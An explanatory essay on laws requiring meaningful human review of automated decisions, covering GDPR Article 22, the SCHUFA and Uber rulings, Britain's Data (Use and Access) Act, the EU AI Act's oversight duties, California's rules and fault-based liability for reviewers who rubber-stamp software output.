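Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* explains that anyone subject to a decision based on contract or consent must also be able to give their point of view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

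European regulators' guidelines, quoted in the Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), warn that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. A bank therefore cannot avoid the article by paying someone just to press a button.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied the rule to SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. If only the lender's refusal had counted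 as a decision, the woman could have been left without an explanation from either company, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain.

Under the judgment, actual authority matters more than formal authority, but the judgment doesn't settle how much reliance on a score is too much. The bail judge in Dane County agreed with the formula in about three-quarters of cases and still seems to have used independent judgement. A lender's high rate of agreement with a score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the score determines the lender's decisions.

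Dutch courts have looked more closely at what the reviewers did. Several drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts for suspected fraud. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's statement that its employees investigated such cases. The appeal court disagreed in 2023 because Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

In a more recent and simpler case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, says the authority also penalised Uber for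 not telling drivers that software was making decisions about them. Uber is appealing and says that people now take part in these decisions.

Hennis also points out that Article 22 binds whichever organisation decides about the person. An employer that buys its software can make the supplier responsible for documentation and testing, but the employer still has to provide the reviewer.

### Britain's test

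British law still distinguishes between human and automated decisions, but since 5 February 2026 it has generally permitted fully automated decisions with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Previously, it prohibited them with exceptions. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

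Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. People who helped design the software do not count, because they finished their work before there was an application to decide.

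The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, presents evidence suggesting that software was often making decisions alone, although most employers believed it only supported human decisions. In one example, the software rates applicants green, amber or red. The hiring manager has been trained to review every application, but she reads the green ones and some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

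Suppose software rates 500 of 1,000 job applicants red, and a proper review takes three minutes. The manager spends 25 hours reviewing the green and amber applications and clicks "reject" on the red ones without reviewing them. By the ICO's reasoning, the manager decided the first 500 applications and the software decided the rest, even though the manager clicked "reject". The employer can either pay for another 25 hours of review or give the red applicants the safeguards for automated decisions.

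The advantage of this choice over the EU's rule is that an employer has less reason to pretend that a human reviews its decisions, because it can admit that its software rejects people without having to fit within a narrow exception. But applicants lose the stronger protection of a ban, and those who don't ask for a human may never get one. Expert witnesses told a parliamentary inquiry that Britain's "deregulatory" approach would fail to protect people's rights, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*.

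That inquiry led to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough. The committee argues that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

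The committee's standard is demanding. Participants in the heart-sound experiment were free to disagree with the machine, but its output still changed some of their correct answers. Having reviewers judge cases independently would come closer to meeting the standard than showing them the machine's recommendation first. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

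### What happens when the reviewer is nominal

People lose the rights that come with an automated decision when the decision counts as human. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) called the resulting practice "quasi-automation", in which somebody looks at the machine's decision for three to five seconds and the organisation then says that a human decided. New York's law on hiring audits creates a similar incentive to say that a human decided.

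The practice is unlawful if the human involvement is fake, but the person affected can seldom find out whether it is. A rejected applicant can see a manager's name on the email but can't tell how long the manager spent on her application.

All automated decision-making must also comply with general data protection principles, equality law and administrative law, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide to human review by LOTI, a London local-government technology body, and the law firm Shoosmiths. English administrative law included a duty to inquire long before these systems existed. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out a school reorganisation that its newly elected leaders opposed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him because he lacked a sufficient factual basis for calling the council unreasonable.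 In the judgment, reported in 1977, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

A benefits officer who signs a refusal knowing only that the software gave a claimant a high fraud score may fail this test, whether or not the law calls the decision automated. The right question is whether the claimant is entitled to the money, and the officer has not looked into that.

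The *Tameside* duty fills only part of the gap, however. It binds only public bodies, so it does not help someone rejected by a private employer. Courts let the public body decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient. A claimant normally has three months at most to start a case, and she may not know that software was involved. If she wins, the court will usually send the decision back to the public body, which may refuse her again after a better inquiry.

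Equality law also prevents public bodies from using a human reviewer as a substitute for evaluating the system itself. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, where an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court held that this check did not satisfy the force's duty to consider equality, because the force had never tried to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex.

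### Building and staffing a system for oversight

The AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, whether or not the decision is "solely" automated. These include many of the systems used in hiring, credit, education, policing and public benefits, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover military systems.

Article 14 requires the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The table shows how these duties apply to recruitment software. The last column gives examples of what an employer might have to do, since the Act leaves most of those details open.

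| What the overseer must be able to do | What the provider could build | What the employer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Instructions that list known weaknesses | Training with real applications |
| Notice malfunctions | A display of unusual patterns in the scores | Time to look at it |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Warnings, or a delay before the score appears | Tests with planted errors |
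| Interpret the output | An explanation of each score | Reviewers who know the job |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A control that changes the result | Freedom to use it without penalty |
| Stop the system | A stop button or similar procedure | A rule on who may stop it |

DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) warns deployers against relying only on the provider's documents, because deployers control the reviewers' time, training and productivity targets. An override button is useless to a manager whose targets leave her ten seconds per applicant. Some public bodies and other deployers must also assess how the system will affect people's rights before using it, and describe how humans will oversee it.

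The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, such as facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt some police and border uses. The second check adds little when both people mistake the same close resemblance for a match.

These duties do not apply yet. The original start date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards companies need to show that they comply were not ready.

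The amendment left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but narrowed their reach. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission can also limit the oversight requirements for products if other EU laws protect people equally well. The amendment also replaced a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning, which doesn't require guaranteeing any particular level. The people a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system must still be competent.

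### California's rules on who must decide

Some laws specify the reviewer's profession. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issues involved must decide. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

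Doctors at Cigna had signed the rejections, so requiring a doctor's signature would have changed little there. The useful part of California's rule is the list of what the doctor must consider. The law sets no minimum time, but a logged review time of 1.2 seconds would be strong evidence that the doctor had not read the patient's history.

The restriction also applies only to decisions that go against the patient's request. If an insurer receives 10,000 requests and its software would approve 8,500, doctors have to examine the other 1,500. At ten minutes each, they spend 250 hours instead of the nearly 1,700 needed to examine every request. Wrong approvals may raise costs for everyone, but they do not leave a patient without treatment.

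California's privacy regulator has more general rules on automated decisions about jobs, housing, education, credit and health care. They took effect in January 2026 and give businesses already using such technology until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If nobody meets this test, the business must generally notify people, let them opt out and explain decisions on request.

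The definition is clearer than "meaningful", and an inspector could check each part of it. But a business can still avoid those duties with a reviewer who follows the machine in almost every case, as long as she does the required analysis. An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped that part. Under the SCHUFA judgment, by contrast, a lender's heavy reliance on a score can bring the score within Article 22.

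None of these definitions depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. A rule about competence and authority is easier to enforce than a rule about accuracy, especially where nobody knows the right answer. But a reviewer can satisfy every definition and still reject good and bad recommendations at the same rate.

### Should the signer be at fault?

Suppose a benefits officer signs a refusal that software recommended, and the refusal turns out to be wrong. The claimant loses €10,000 and sues. Under *fault-based liability*, the claimant has to show that someone failed to take proper care and that this failure caused the loss.

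Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar, argues that the signature should not settle who was at fault. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) summarises her comparison of Spanish and French law. She proposes four conditions for effective control: access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real opportunity to contradict it, and effective power to intervene. A court would then ask whether the signer had this control and whether she used it. An officer who had the file and an hour to read it, but signed without opening it, could still be at fault.

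Poor oversight alone would not make anyone liable, because the claimant must also prove that it caused the harm. If it is uncertain whether a proper review would have helped, a court may compensate the claimant for the lost chance. For example, if a careful reviewer would have had a 60% chance of catching the error, the claimant might receive €6,000 for a €10,000 loss.

An officer's lack of control does not automatically make her employer or the supplier liable either. Silva Urdaneta argues that the court should determine who controlled the conditions that mattered. If the agency allowed 43 seconds per case, its managers are probably at fault, but if the supplier concealed a known defect, the supplier may be at fault. Articles 14 and 26 could help a court decide what proper care requires, although breaching them would not establish liability on its own.

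This approach would make it harder to use reviewers as moral crumple zones. But an injured person may have to work out who is responsible under an arrangement she cannot see, while each party blames another. Rules that make employers liable for their staff's negligence reduce this problem, and the outcome may differ between Spain and France partly for that reason. Contracts can make the problem worse. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that powerful technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

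A claimant sometimes doesn't need to prove fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It applies to harm such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it could help a patient injured by defective diagnostic software but not someone wrongly refused a benefit.

### Do these duties change decisions?

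No published study appears to have measured whether coming under one of these rules made an organisation's decisions more accurate or fairer. Such evidence cannot exist yet for Article 14, because the duty does not yet apply.

The best evidence on Article 22 concerns compliance, and it is discouraging. Regulators had warned against token reviewers for years, but most of the employers the ICO dealt with still mistook automated rejections for human decisions. In a survey the ICO cites, 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Neither source shows whether a real reviewer would have chosen better candidates.

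Enforcement may have changed Uber's behaviour. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, report that the conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and then stopped. The drivers' 2020 complaint may have contributed, but the fine could not have caused the change because it came years later. To know whether drivers are better off, we would also need to know how often Uber's reviewers now overturn the software's decisions and how often the reviewers are right.

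Experiments give reason to doubt that some required measures will be enough. Article 14 calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but in the European hiring and lending experiment, the AI still shifted people's choices after they were warned that it might lead them to discriminate. In Kenya, officers responded to alerts much more often after coaching and comparisons with their colleagues, but the law does not specifically require either measure. These results leave unanswered Green's criticism that oversight policies assume abilities people may not have.

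EDPS guidance sets a better standard by defining effective oversight as having a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". In its newer checklist, as DLA Piper describes it, the EDPS asks organisations to record error-detection rates, successful appeals and the results of sample reviews. If regulators collected these figures before and after the AI Act's duties begin, they could find out whether the duties work. To detect a fall in wrong decisions from 10% to 8%, they would need to check a random sample of about 3,200 decisions from each period. The first sample has to come from decisions made before December 2027.
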